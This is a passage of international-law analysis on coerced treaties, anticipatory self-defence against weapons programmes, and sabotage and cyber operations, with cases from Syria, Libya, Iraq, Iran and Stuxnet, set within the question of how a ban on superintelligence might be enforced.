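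A coerced treaty is void from the start, even if the coerced state later accepts it. If a state was forced into a treaty with many members, only its own membership is void. Lawyers disagree about who decides whether a treaty was coerced, and about whether the Security Council can validate a coerced agreement by endorsing it afterwards. Rasmussen thinks it can, and cites the Council's approval in 2015 of the Minsk peace plan for eastern Ukraine. Others reply that nobody can validate a treaty that never had legal force.

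If a coalition threatened airstrikes to push a country into joining a ban on superintelligence, the country might not be legally bound by the ban.

### Syria joins the Chemical Weapons Convention

On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. The United States prepared to strike Syria, and President Obama asked Congress to approve the strike. Two senators drafted a resolution that gave Syria 45 days to sign the Chemical Weapons Convention before the US government considered using "all elements of national power".

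On 7 September 2013, Goldsmith pointed out in *Manchin/Heitcamp Syria Proposal and the Vienna Convention on Treaties* that if Syria ratified a treaty under threat of force, it would have "a good argument that the ratification was void". He could not imagine Syria giving in.

Kerry said that President Assad could avoid an attack by handing over his chemical weapons. Russia turned the remark into a proposal, and Syria accepted. Kerry kept the threat of force in place while he negotiated with the Russians in Geneva, Common Dreams (2013) reported. Within a week of his remark, on 14 September 2013, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan for destroying the weapons. Hayashi (2018), in *Benefits of a Legally Non-Binding Agreement*, classifies the plan as a political deal with no force as a treaty. Syria deposited its accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention the same day, and the convention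 took effect for Syria on 14 October (OPCW-UN Joint Mission, *Syria's accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention enters into force*, 2013).

On 27 September 2013, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2118, which banned Syria from having chemical weapons and required it to give inspectors unrestricted access. If Syria did not comply, the Council would impose measures under Chapter VII. The United Nations' *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria’s Chemical Weapons* (2013) records that the resolution's two sponsors emphasised different things. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, stressed that it allowed no coercive measures, and the US Secretary of State, John Kerry, that breaking it would have consequences. Both were right, because the Council had promised measures but not yet authorised any. Imposing them required another vote, and in February 2017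 Russia and China vetoed a draft that would have imposed sanctions over chemical attacks in Syria.

### Whether the accession was valid

The American threat to strike Syria was probably unlawful, because the UN Security Council had not authorised strikes and Syria had not attacked the United States. The humanitarian exception asserted by the British government might have covered the strikes, but few states accept that exception.

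It is harder to say whether the threat procured Syria's accession. Syria had stayed out of the convention for two decades and joined within four weeks of the attack. *Germany works to strengthen the international response*, from the German Practice in International Law (GPIL) project, describes the Syrian government as acting under the threat of intervention. Assad told Russian television that he had acted because of Russia's proposal, not American threats. He had an obvious reason to deny giving in, but the threat had also weakened by then, since the British Parliament had voted against taking part and Obama seemed likely to lose the vote in Congress.

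Whether coercion made Syria's accession void turned out to matter little. No government, including Syria's, has treated it as void, and Resolution 2118 bound Syria through the UN Charter whether or not the accession was valid. The governments' silence alone could not make a coerced treaty valid, because under the Vienna Convention a state does not lose this objection by failing to raise it. A coalition that threatened a country into joining some other ban could not count on a similar resolution, since Resolution 2118 needed the votes of Russia and China.

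### What the threat achieved in Syria

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. The last of them left the country in June 2014, and by January 2016 the OPCW had confirmed that the whole declared stockpile had been destroyed. Airstrikes probably could not have destroyed it safely, since bombing a chemical depot risks spreading its contents.

Syria had not declared its entire chemical weapons program. Stanley-Ryan recounts in *Achieving Chemical Weapons Convention Compliance in the Aftermath of Khan Shaykhun* that a sarin attack killed 80 people in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. The United States struck Syria in response that year, and again with allies in 2018.

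Much of the hidden arsenal came to light only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In May 2026 inspectors working with the new government found undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used in Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). By September the authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such effort since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). Syria's state news agency says the government has also given the OPCW about 100,000 documents on the old programme (Jeles, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*, 2026).

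The American threat of force, with Russia's help, led Syria to give up most of its large chemical arsenal during a civil war. The threat probably worked as well as it did because Assad could comply and stay in power. But he was also able to keep some weapons despite the threats. A ban on superintelligence could not tolerate such partial compliance, although a large data centre may be harder to hide than a few dozen bombs.

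### Libya in 2003

On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The American vice president, Dick Cheney, credited the invasion of Iraq, and often pointed out that the announcement came five days after the world learned of Saddam Hussein's capture.

The chronology in *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) undermines this story. Libya had explored a deal in secret talks from 1999 and approached British intelligence again in early 2003, before the invasion of Iraq. In October, American and British agents intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya and privately told the Libyans what they had found. In early December, before Saddam's capture, Libya gave up its warhead designs. The capture made the Libyan leader, Muammar Qaddafi, hesitate, and he went ahead only after the British prime minister, Tony Blair, telephoned to reassure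 him.

Sanctions are another possible explanation. By 2003 Libya was producing about half as much oil as at its peak in the 1970s, and a quarter of its workforce was unemployed. Qaddafi badly wanted American sanctions lifted. But he had kept buying nuclear equipment during years of painful sanctions. In late 2001 or early 2002, when American threats had also become more believable, Libya paid the Pakistani smuggler A. Q. Khan $100 million to $200 million for a plant with 10,000 centrifuges.

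Some historians think Qaddafi gave up little of value because his engineers could not make the equipment work. Pauly answers that Qaddafi believed in the programme and was still importing parts in late 2003.

In Pauly's view, Qaddafi needed to believe he would be safe after disarming. The American and British negotiators kept the ship's seizure secret, passed on a personal message from President Bush, and hid the talks from Israel and from American officials who might have wrecked them. This explanation fits the timing better than the threat or the sanctions alone. But the evidence comes largely from the recollections of people involved in the talks, and Pauly does not suggest that reassurance would have worked without pressure.

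Article 52 has little bearing on the nuclear part of the deal, because Libya had joined the NPT in 1975 and was only agreeing to keep a promise it had already made. That earlier promise did not make it lawful to threaten an attack.

### Why the target has to believe it will be safe

Like a threat of sanctions, a threat of force works only if the target expects to be better off complying. In a profile by Harvard's Belfer Center, Pauly uses the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a person who shouts "Stop or I'll shoot", which is also a promise not to shoot someone who stops. A government that masses troops and talks of overthrowing a regime makes its threat more believable but its promise of restraint less believable. Pauly calls this difficulty the assurance dilemma.

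This may help explain why powerful countries are poor at coercion. Pauly cites counts in which American threats succeeded between 18 and 31 per cent of the time. These counts probably understate the effect of threats, because they have the same selection effect as the counts of sanctions. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* adds that the credibility of a promise of restraint depends partly on a state's reputation for keeping such promises.

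The 2011 intervention in Libya damaged that reputation. In June 2006 the United Kingdom had signed a letter in which it and Libya each promised not to threaten or use force against the other. In 2011 British, American and other aircraft bombed Qaddafi's forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him. Pauly calls this a broken promise. Britain had a good legal answer, because the Security Council had authorised force to protect civilians, but the letter still had not protected Qaddafi. North Korea said at the time that the 2003 deal had been a trick to disarm Libya before invading it. By most accounts, President Obama's advisers hardly discussed what other governments would learn from the intervention about disarming.

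The talks between the United States and Iran in February 2026 did further damage. In January President Trump had sent warships towards Iran and threatened an attack worse than the one in June 2025 unless it made a deal. Indirect talks began in Oman on 6 February, and on 20 February Trump set a ten-day deadline. After a third round in Geneva on 26 February, both sides agreed to continue. The next day Oman's foreign minister, the mediator, said that Iran had agreed never to stockpile enriched uranium and to accept full verification. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, before the deadline had passed.

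The American envoy, Steve Witkoff, said Iran had insisted on its right to enrich uranium and rejected a proposal to stop. Diplomats who knew about the talks accused him of misrepresenting Iran's position. It is therefore unclear how close the two sides were to an agreement. Either way, Iran could reasonably conclude that negotiating had not protected it.

Brincat and Naranjo Cáceres, two academics in Australia, argue that attacking during negotiations also breached the duty of good faith in Article 2(2) of the Charter. This adds little to the main legal question, which is whether the attack was valid self-defence. If it was, the talks did not make it unlawful, though they made it harder to show that force was necessary. If it was not, the threats of January and February were unlawful too, and Iran could have argued under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention that any treaty the threats produced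 was void.

A treaty could make a promise of safety more believable by requiring a collective decision before any strike, but only if its strongest members gave up attacking on their own.

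## Self-defence against a weapon not yet built

Governments that bomb another country's weapons programme without the Security Council's permission usually call it self-defence, because the UN Charter leaves them no other lawful ground. Article 51 requires an armed attack before a state can act in self-defence. An unfinished reactor or an enrichment plant is not an armed attack, so a government that bombs one has to argue that an attack was coming or already under way. Israel and the United States have made both arguments about Iran.

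### The limits on self-defence

Only the gravest uses of force count as an armed attack. In Nicaragua v. United States, the International Court of Justice used the scale and effects of an operation to distinguish an armed attack from a mere border incident. A state can also commit an armed attack through others, by sending armed bands across a border or by being substantially involved in their attacks. The Court did not think supplying weapons or logistical help was enough. Iran has armed and financed groups that attack Israel and American forces, so lawyers argue about how deeply it was involved in their attacks.

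Self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. Force is necessary if peaceful means have failed or are unlikely to work. It is proportionate if it is no greater than needed to stop or avert the attack, which may be more or less force than the attacker used.

Lawyers who accept self-defence before an attack has begun generally require the attack to be imminent. The classic test comes from a dispute over the Caroline, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels against British rule. In December 1837 British forces from Canada crossed the Niagara River and destroyed it. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The British government accepted this standard but maintained that its men had met it. Lawyers still apply Webster's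 words as the Caroline test, although he wrote them when states could lawfully go to war for almost any reason.

### Two readings of imminence

On the older reading, an attack is imminent only if it is about to happen, which gives diplomacy as long as possible to work. On the newer reading, it is imminent once the defender has reached its "last window of opportunity" to stop it, even if the attack is still some way off.

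The American scholar Michael Schmitt set out a version of the newer reading in *Preemptive Strategies in International Law* (2003) and applied it to Iran in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). In his view, a state may strike first in self-defence only if its adversary is able to attack and irrevocably committed to doing so, and the state is about to lose its last chance to defend itself effectively. If any of these conditions is missing, Schmitt calls the strike preventive, and he sees no legal basis for it without a Security Council resolution.

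Suppose a government has ordered a missile attack for three months from now, and next week it will move the missiles into bunkers that no bomb can reach. The country it plans to attack may strike this week under the last-window reading, but must wait under the older one. If the government has built the missiles but hasn't decided to use them, neither reading allows a strike, no matter how hard the missiles will be to reach later.

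States disagree about how early self-defence may begin. Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law at the University of Reading, explains in *Are the US–Israeli strikes on Iran justified under international law?* (Middle East Eye, 2026) that some states, especially in the global South, reject self-defence against any attack that has not begun. Tom Dannenbaum and Rebecca Hamilton's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (Just Security, 2026) names Israel, the United Kingdom and Australia as supporters of the last-window reading.

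| Position | When a state may use force | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict reading of Article 51 | Once an armed attack has begun | Many states in the global South |
| Anticipatory, measured in time | When an attack is about to happen | Lawyers who read the Caroline test literally |
| Anticipatory, last window | At the last chance to stop an attack to which the enemy is committed | Israel, the United Kingdom, Australia |
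| Preventive | Against a danger that may arise later | Almost no government openly |

The United States came close to the preventive position in its 2002 National Security Strategy, which proposed acting against threats even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain. Britain, its closest ally in Iraq, rejected this position. Peter Goldsmith told the House of Lords in 2004 that the law allowed force against an imminent attack but not against a more remote threat.

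### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad. Israel told the Security Council that Iraq considered itself at war with Israel and meant to use the reactor to make nuclear bombs. It also argued that the reactor would soon be running, and that bombing it then would spread radioactive material over the city. This was an early form of the last-window argument, but the window was for destroying the reactor without contaminating Baghdad, and Israel did not show that Iraq had decided to attack.

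The Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which condemned the raid as a "clear violation of the Charter of the United Nations" and called on Israel not to repeat it. The resolution recognised Iraq's right to redress but imposed no sanctions.

The United States voted in favour. According to Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum* (2026), the US government reasoned that there was no evidence of a planned Iraqi attack, and that one state's capacity to destroy another did not justify force. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador, gave the Council a narrower reason, that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. On her account, a strike might have been justified if diplomacy had plainly failed.

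Resolution 487 remains the clearest collective judgement on bombing a reactor, but it does not settle whether a proven breach of a weapons ban would strengthen the attacker's case. The Council had no need to consider this after Israel's attack, because it noted that Iraq belonged to the NPT, had accepted safeguards and, according to the IAEA, had applied them satisfactorily.

### Syria in 2007, and what silence proves

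On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in eastern Syria. American officials later identified it as a nearly finished reactor built with North Korean help. Schmitt places the raid, like the one on Osirak, under the Begin Doctrine, Israel's policy of preventing its regional enemies from acquiring nuclear weapons.

Few governments protested this time. Syria complained to the UN that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace and dropped munitions, but it denied having a reactor and did not seek a resolution condemning the raid. North Korea also protested, and the Security Council took no action. Israel did not officially admit to the raid until 2018.

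The failure of states to react to Israel's strike in September 2007 is weak evidence that they had come to accept such strikes in the 26 years since Osirak. Under the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on customary law, a failure to react can be evidence that states accept a practice as lawful, but only if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for it. Most governments did not know at the time what Israel had bombed, and Israel had offered no legal argument for them to accept or reject.

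The silence became somewhat more meaningful in April 2008, when the United States published its intelligence on the reactor and governments still said little. They may have been glad that Syria had lost a secret reactor without believing that Israel had a right to destroy it. The episode is good evidence that other states will sometimes tolerate a strike on a weapons programme, but it is weak evidence of a legal right to carry one out, partly because Israel did not publicly claim such a right at the time.

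### Israel's case for the strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025 and publicly defended the attack in a letter to the Security Council four days later. It described an "existential and imminent threat" from Iran's nuclear and missile programmes and from attacks by the groups Iran supported. It said that diplomacy had failed and that this was the last window of opportunity "to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons". Adil Haque quotes the letter in *Indefensible* (Just Security, 2025) and points out that Israel did not expressly invoke Article 51.

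Israel also described the window as its last chance to stop Iran from acquiring a weapon, whereas Schmitt reads it as the defender's last chance to stop an attack, which comes much later. Acquiring nuclear weapons does not necessarily lead to an attack, since nine countries have them and none has used them in war since 1945.

Schmitt nevertheless thought the strikes might be lawful. He took Iranian leaders' repeated calls for Israel's destruction as reasonable evidence of intent, and argued that the side making such threats should bear the risk of being believed. Iran had no bomb, but he was willing to count a capability it might soon acquire, since it could assemble a weapon secretly and store it underground. He also thought a state has more leeway when its survival is threatened. But he conceded that he was reading each condition somewhat liberally, and that a reasonable lawyer could find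 the strikes unlawful.

This argument is weakest on intent. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not authorised one. Haque adds that Israel has dozens of nuclear weapons and would answer a nuclear attack in kind, so Iran's leaders would destroy their own country by launching one. Hostile speeches and a suspicious programme fall well short of the irrevocable commitment that Schmitt's own test requires, though deterrence may not reassure Israelis who have heard Iranian threats for decades.

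Israel may have had better evidence that it did not publish. It reportedly believed that Iran was making final preparations to test the assembly of a weapon. In Mekay's *Airstrikes on Iran* (2025), D'Alessandra said that the legality of the strikes depended heavily on whether the threat was imminent, and that the state using force had to supply enough information to show that it was. Secret intelligence might persuade a government to strike, but other states cannot assess a legal claim that rests on it.

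### The claim that a war was already under way

Israel's second argument avoids the question of imminence. On 18 June 2025, Israel's deputy attorney general wrote that the operation was part of an armed conflict that had been going on for years. If so, Israel was escalating an existing war and did not have to justify starting one.

Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany, two Israeli legal scholars, developed this argument in Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* (2025). Iran-backed groups had been attacking Israel since October 2023. Iran itself had fired hundreds of missiles and drones at Israel in April and October 2024, and its leaders were still threatening more. Cohen and Shany thought it artificial to treat each exchange as a separate event. They accepted that force in a war of self-defence must remain necessary and proportionate throughout, but argued that a state already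 under attack need not wait for its enemy's next escalation to become imminent.

Haque replies that this confuses two bodies of law. The rules that protect prisoners and civilians apply once there is an armed conflict, and lawyers define the term broadly so that those protections start early and last through lulls. The capture of a single soldier can be enough to count as one. Lawyers define "armed attack" narrowly because it gives a state the right to use force. If an ongoing conflict also gave that right, Iran would have been just as free to bomb Israel on 12 June.

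This reply defeats the simplest version of the argument, that any conflict permits any escalation. It is less effective against Cohen and Shany, because they also claim that Israel was the victim of continuing armed attacks in which Iran was substantially involved. Haque answers that Israel did not aim its strikes at the groups carrying out these attacks or at Iran's supply lines to them. Missiles fired from Yemen could hardly make it necessary to bomb an enrichment plant in Iran.

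Schmitt takes a position between them. He thinks that Israel and Iran had long been at war, but that a major change in the fighting after a lull, such as an attack on nuclear sites, needs its own justification. That seems right, because otherwise a state that had once been attacked could choose, months or years later, to start a far larger war.

The strongest support for the June strikes comes from Steven Zipperstein and Andrew Tucker in the journal *JUSTICE*. They argue that Israel was responding to the invasion of October 2023 and the rocket, drone and missile attacks that followed, and that the operation also answered a grave and imminent nuclear threat. They challenge critics to name another course that would have removed the threat with less harm. That is a reasonable demand when discussing necessity, but the lack of a better way to destroy a weapon that a rival might build does not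 give a government a right of self-defence.

### The war that began in February 2026

Cohen and Shany thought their argument was weaker the second time. In Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026), they point to two changes since June 2025. First, Israel had reached ceasefires with Iran and Hamas, after an earlier one covering Hezbollah in Lebanon, and major fighting had stopped or sharply declined. Second, the June strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme, so the danger was less pressing. Schmitt also concluded before the war that he could not find a justification like the one he had considered possible in 2025.

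The American government gave several explanations for the attack of 28 February. President Trump said that Iran had been about to attack first. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that Israel was going to attack anyway and that Iran would then have retaliated against American forces. Rubio later withdrew the suggestion that Israel's plans had determined the American decision to attack. In a letter to the Security Council on 10 March, the United States claimed to be acting in self-defence and in the collective self-defence of Israel, in a conflict that was already under way.

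D'Alessandra rejects these claims on the evidence available in March 2026. She finds no evidence of an imminent Iranian attack, whether imminence means that an attack is close in time or that the target has its last opportunity to prevent one. American intelligence assessed only that Iran could begin developing a missile able to reach the United States before 2035 if it chose to. She also finds no active hostilities between the United States and Iran just before the war.

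Rubio's explanation fails for a different reason. D'Alessandra draws on the Israeli lawyer Eliav Lieblich, who argues that a state cannot claim self-defence against retaliation for an attack it is taking part in. The United States supplied intelligence for the Israeli strike that killed Khamenei at the start of the war. If it mainly wanted to protect its troops, it could have stayed out of the attack and tried to dissuade Israel.

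Milanovic reached the same conclusion on the first day. He said that even on the broadest understanding of imminence, Iran was not about to attack either country, and that striking during negotiations was "hardly a defensive act that was strictly necessary". Dorf on Law's *Trump's War Against Iran Violates International Law* (2026) argues that the war would have been unlawful even if Iran had been days away from having enough material for a bomb. That is true on the strict reading and on the reading that measures imminence in time. Under the last-window reading, it would depend on whether Iran had also decided to use the bomb.

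### The American legal defence

The State Department published the fullest official defence, *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), on 21 April, almost two months into the war. Reed Rubinstein, the department's legal adviser, wrote that the United States did not base its case on an imminent attack. He argued that Iran had been attacking Americans directly and through armed groups since 1979, and that Iran and its allies in Iraq and Syria had carried out more than a hundred attacks between 2021 and 2024 alone. In his view, the ceasefire of June 2025 had only paused the conflict, since all sides kept preparing to fight. He concluded that the United States could resume fighting without showing again that an attack was imminent or that force was necessary and proportionate, although he thought it could do so if required.

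The reply in *Just Security* begins with the government's own statements. Trump announced in June 2025 that the war had officially ended, and the State Department later listed it among eight wars he had ended. Rubinstein identified no Iranian attack on either country after that. His test for when a conflict ends comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which works to protect people in wartime and avoids judging whether a war is lawful.

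The reply also disputes how the fighting started. Iran's missile attack of April 2024 followed an Israeli strike on an Iranian government building in Damascus, and its October attack followed Israeli strikes on Iranian officers and allies, including a Hamas leader killed in Tehran. That does not make the Iranian attacks lawful, since retaliation is not self-defence either, but it makes it harder to present Iran as solely responsible for the conflict. Russia and Ukraine were also in an armed conflict before February 2022, and few lawyers think that this excused Russia's invasion.

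Rubinstein's claim that necessity no longer needs checking is the least persuasive part of his case. He relied on Brian Egan, an earlier legal adviser, who said in 2016 that a state lawfully fighting an armed group need not prove an imminent attack before each new strike. Egan was discussing only imminence, and he assumed that the state's initial resort to force was lawful.

Kenneth Watkin, a former head of the Canadian military's legal branch, offers a more careful defence in Just Security's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026). He argues that lawyers should judge a long series of attacks as a whole, because treating each one separately rewards a state that spreads its violence out or acts through others. He accepts that necessity and proportionality still apply during a war, so he asks what had changed since Trump declared Iran's nuclear sites "obliterated", and why regime change, if that was the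 aim, was needed for anyone's security. Those questions expose a serious weakness in the American case even if the conflict never ended.

The American claim of collective self-defence adds little, because it depends on Israel's own claim of self-defence. Xu writes in *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) that the state receiving help must have suffered an armed attack and must have asked for or agreed to the help. Israel's request satisfies only the second condition. The United States could join in if Israel was lawfully defending itself, but an alliance alone could not make the American attack lawful.

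### Does breaking a weapons ban add anything?

A treaty ban would be much easier to enforce if a finding of breach, like the one the IAEA's Board made the day before Israel's attack in June 2025, gave other states some right to use force.

One argument that a treaty violation adds nothing to a claim of self-defence is that a government can deceive inspectors for years without attacking anyone. Haque notes that the Board itself described Iran's failures as raising questions for the Security Council. Cohen and Shany defend the 2025 strikes on other grounds, but agree that evidence of Iran's violations does not make preventive force lawful. Shany repeated the point about the second war, saying that even if Iran had been required to halt its programmes, Israel had no right to "unilaterally enforce" that duty (Sharon, 2026, *To some, legally problematic strikes on Iran clear a higher bar*).

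Under the ordinary law on breaches, countermeasures may not involve force either. In IFSH's *Legal Aspects of Attacks on Iranian Nuclear Facilities* (2025), Maria Kurando adds that the possible pursuit of nuclear weapons is not in itself an imminent armed attack.

Two hostile governments building identical bombs pose the same danger to their neighbour, even if one has joined the NPT and the other has not. If a breach of the treaty by itself created a right of self-defence, the neighbour could bomb the member but not the non-member, and any government with doubts about its future would be safer never joining.

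On the opposing argument, the breach is evidence that force is necessary. A government that hides material from inspectors gives others reason to doubt its explanations and makes inspection a less reliable alternative to force. Schmitt suggests that the Board's finding could be seen as closing off one diplomatic route, since Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment plant in a secure location. Cohen and Shany count the finding among the developments that might justify a powerful attack during an ongoing war. Rubinstein lists "defiance of international safeguards" among the facts that governments may weigh when judging whether a nuclear attack is imminent.

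Some lawyers would give necessity an even larger role. The Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* argues for making necessity, rather than imminence, the central test of self-defence. A finding of breach would then have more influence, and so would a government's own estimate of how long it could safely wait, which outsiders find very hard to check.

The argument from necessity is sound within limits. Necessity restricts the right of self-defence but does not create it, so the defender must still face an armed attack that has begun or is imminent. The breach must also provide evidence relevant to that attack. The 2025 finding gave good reason for suspicion but little evidence of whether Iran had decided to bomb Israel. Evidence that a government was assembling a warhead and preparing to launch it would matter far more, whether or not a treaty forbade either step.

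A finding of breach can weaken the case for force, because it opens peaceful procedures that the parties have not yet tried. When the strikes began in June 2025, the Board had not reported Iran to the Security Council, the European governments had not started snapback, and a sixth round of talks between the United States and Iran was two days away. Xu treats snapback as the lawful alternative that the strikes obstructed. Defenders of the strikes can answer that none of these steps would have stopped a determined government in time. They would need to show how little time was left, so their case would still depend on imminence.

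Inspections are therefore more useful to the drafters of a new ban than a clause declaring every breach an armed attack. Good inspectors could supply evidence that a state would need to claim self-defence later. The clause could not widen Article 51, because the UN Charter prevails over other treaties. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence would also have to explain how building a computer system could amount to an armed attack.

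### Whether states are changing the rule

Governments' reactions to the two campaigns could change customary law. In June 2025 the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Saudi Arabia condemned Israel's attack, while the United States, France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to defend itself. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which includes China, Russia and Iran, called the strikes a "gross violation of international law" in a statement reproduced on Völkerrechtsblog, a German international law site. French President Emmanuel Macron said the American strikes had no legal framework but that there was "a legitimacy" in neutralising Iran's nuclear sites.

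Western reactions were just as divided in 2026, according to Shany and Cohen. Canada and Australia supported the operation within hours, and Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and New Zealand backed its aims without judging whether it was lawful. Spain and Italy denied that it was lawful, and France criticised it while blaming Iran for the wider escalation. China and Russia condemned the attack, and the African Union condemned both it and Iran's retaliation. Britain declined to join the first strikes on legal grounds, then let American aircraft use its bases to strike missile sites from which Iran was attacking other countries in the region.

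Shany and Cohen see two ideas returning in these responses. One is that an attack can be illegal but legitimate, which is how many governments saw NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo. The other is a right of self-preservation, which nineteenth-century states used to justify almost any force they considered vital to their survival. Shany and Cohen consider both ideas dangerous but blame the Security Council's paralysis for making them attractive. Dannenbaum and Hamilton reply that Israel and the United States did not propose a rule that they would let other states use, or even ask the Council or the General Assembly for support.

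So far, governments' reactions are poor evidence of a new legal right, because excusing an act while admitting that it is illegal does not change the rule. Several governments that sympathised with the war avoided calling it lawful. Belgium's foreign minister said the way the operation was conducted did not comply with the rules, but called it justified for global security. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, later described it as inconsistent with international law.

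The American and Israeli arguments also leave much of the old rule intact, because both countries claimed to be victims of armed attacks. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice said that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by appealing to the rule's own exceptions. But Chatham House's *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force* (2026) warns that the attacks set precedents for other countries that want to use force regardless of the law. Such precedents can deprive a prohibition of much of its practical effect before any court says that it has changed.

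A footnote to Rubinstein's statement comes closer to proposing a new rule. He wrote that the last effective chance to defend civilians from a nuclear attack by Iran "or other rogue regime" would come before the regime obtained the weapon. Such a rule would let states strike before their enemy had a bomb or had decided to use one. He did not define a rogue regime or say who would decide which governments qualified.

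## Sabotage, cyber operations and seizure at sea

Governments have often tried to slow a weapons programme without openly attacking it, by planting malware, setting off explosives, killing scientists or diverting cargo ships. They rarely offer a legal defence when they do this in secret, but the law still applies.

### Four thresholds

Sabotage abroad can cross four legal thresholds. On most governments' reading, only the highest gives the victim a right to respond with force.

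| Threshold | What it takes | What the victim may do |
|---|---|---|
| Violation of sovereignty | Acting or causing damage on another state's territory without its consent | Countermeasures, without force |
| Unlawful intervention | Coercing a state over a matter it may decide freely | Countermeasures, without force |
| Use of force | An act comparable to military force in scale and effects | Countermeasures, without force; the United States would also allow self-defence |
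| Armed attack | One of the gravest uses of force | Self-defence |

A good motive does not excuse a violation of sovereignty. In 1946 mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers and killed more than forty sailors. The British navy then swept the channel for mines without Albania's permission, partly to collect evidence. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the deaths, but also held that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty. A treaty member that broke into a foreign laboratory to prove a breach of the treaty would face the same objection.

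Secret sabotage can also have legal consequences once the culprit is known. In 1985 French agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace protest ship, in Auckland harbour, killing a photographer. France eventually apologised to New Zealand and paid it seven million dollars.

As with economic pressure, the charge of unlawful intervention is weaker when the target state has joined the ban, but sabotaging its forbidden project would still violate its sovereignty.

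Britain said in 2018 that no separate rule of sovereignty applies to cyber operations, which would make much minor disruption lawful. Arimatsu and Schmitt (2021), in *The Plea of Necessity*, found no other state that shared this view. Governments that accept the rule agree that an operation breaches it by causing damage, injury or a permanent loss of function, but they disagree about how much lesser disruption is enough.

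### The scale and effects test

In 2007 a wave of cyber operations, mostly launched from Russian territory, hit Estonia, a NATO member. Schmitt recalls in the Lieber Institute's *The Evolution of Cyber Jus ad Bellum Thresholds* that NATO governments' lawyers were not ready to say whether this was an armed attack. Two years later a NATO-affiliated research centre in Tallinn, the Estonian capital, asked him to lead a group of experts in working out how existing law applied to cyber operations. They published the Tallinn Manual in 2013 and a second edition in 2017. The manual is not binding, but governments often cite it.

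The Manual classifies a cyber operation as a use of force if its "scale and effects" are comparable to those of other operations that count as force. The experts took the phrase from the International Court of Justice's judgment in the Nicaragua case, which used it to identify armed attacks, and applied it to the lower threshold for a use of force. An operation that injures people or destroys objects clearly qualifies. For less visible harm, the experts suggest considering how severe, immediate and direct the effects are, how deeply the operation intrudes, and whether it has a military character, among other factors.

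These factors guide judgement but do not decide every case. Suppose malware spoils a month of computation on an AI training run but leaves the chips intact. The severity then depends on how much the lost work was worth. Norway holds that sabotage of a banking system may amount to force if it causes widespread economic effects, and France does not rule out that an operation without physical effects could be force. A spoiled training run would probably fall short of Norway's example. Malware that destroyed the chips would be much closer to force.

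### Stuxnet

In June 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, malware that had reached the control systems of Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site. It damaged the centrifuges that enrich uranium there, and by a common estimate Iran lost about a thousand of them. Journalists traced it to an American and Israeli programme that began under President George W. Bush, though neither government has acknowledged it.

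The Tallinn Manual's experts agreed unanimously that Stuxnet was an act of force, Schmitt told The Washington Times (2013). This question was easy to settle because Stuxnet caused physical damage, and the Manual treats damaging or destroying objects as plainly a use of force. *Stuxnet an "Act of Force" Against Iran* (Arms Control Law, 2013) agreed that it had breached Article 2(4) of the UN Charter.

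Force can still be lawful in self-defence, but Stuxnet would be hard to justify on that ground. Its makers are thought to have been developing it since at least 2005. An operation that takes years to prepare does not look like a response to an imminent attack, and Iran had no nuclear weapon to attack with.

The experts split on whether Stuxnet's damage was severe enough to be an armed attack. If agents had blown up the same thousand machines, many lawyers would have called it an armed attack, and under a test based on effects it should not matter that the weapon was software. But Stuxnet hurt nobody, its physical damage stayed within one plant, and Iran could replace the machines. The Court distinguished armed attacks from lesser uses of force but did not specify how much damage an armed attack requires.

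The answer would have determined whether Iran could lawfully respond with force while the operation continued. The United States holds that every use of force is an armed attack, so if it helped to make Stuxnet, Iran had a right of self-defence under American legal doctrine.

In November 2010 Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted only that enemies had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges, and Iran did not bring a claim of armed attack to the Security Council. It may have wanted to hide its losses, or lacked proof of who was responsible. Other governments also said little, and those that hack their rivals have a reason to keep the rules vague. As with the Israeli raid on Syria in 2007, silence about an operation that nobody has admitted or defended is weak evidence that states think it lawful.

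By 2021, no state had invoked self-defence in response to a cyber operation, according to Arimatsu and Schmitt. A year later, Schmitt found that most states had still not said where they would draw either threshold, though most of those that had addressed the use of force favoured some version of the scale and effects test. The African Union and the European Union each issued a common position in 2024. General statements like these make the test more authoritative, but the classification of Stuxnet still rests mainly on expert opinion.

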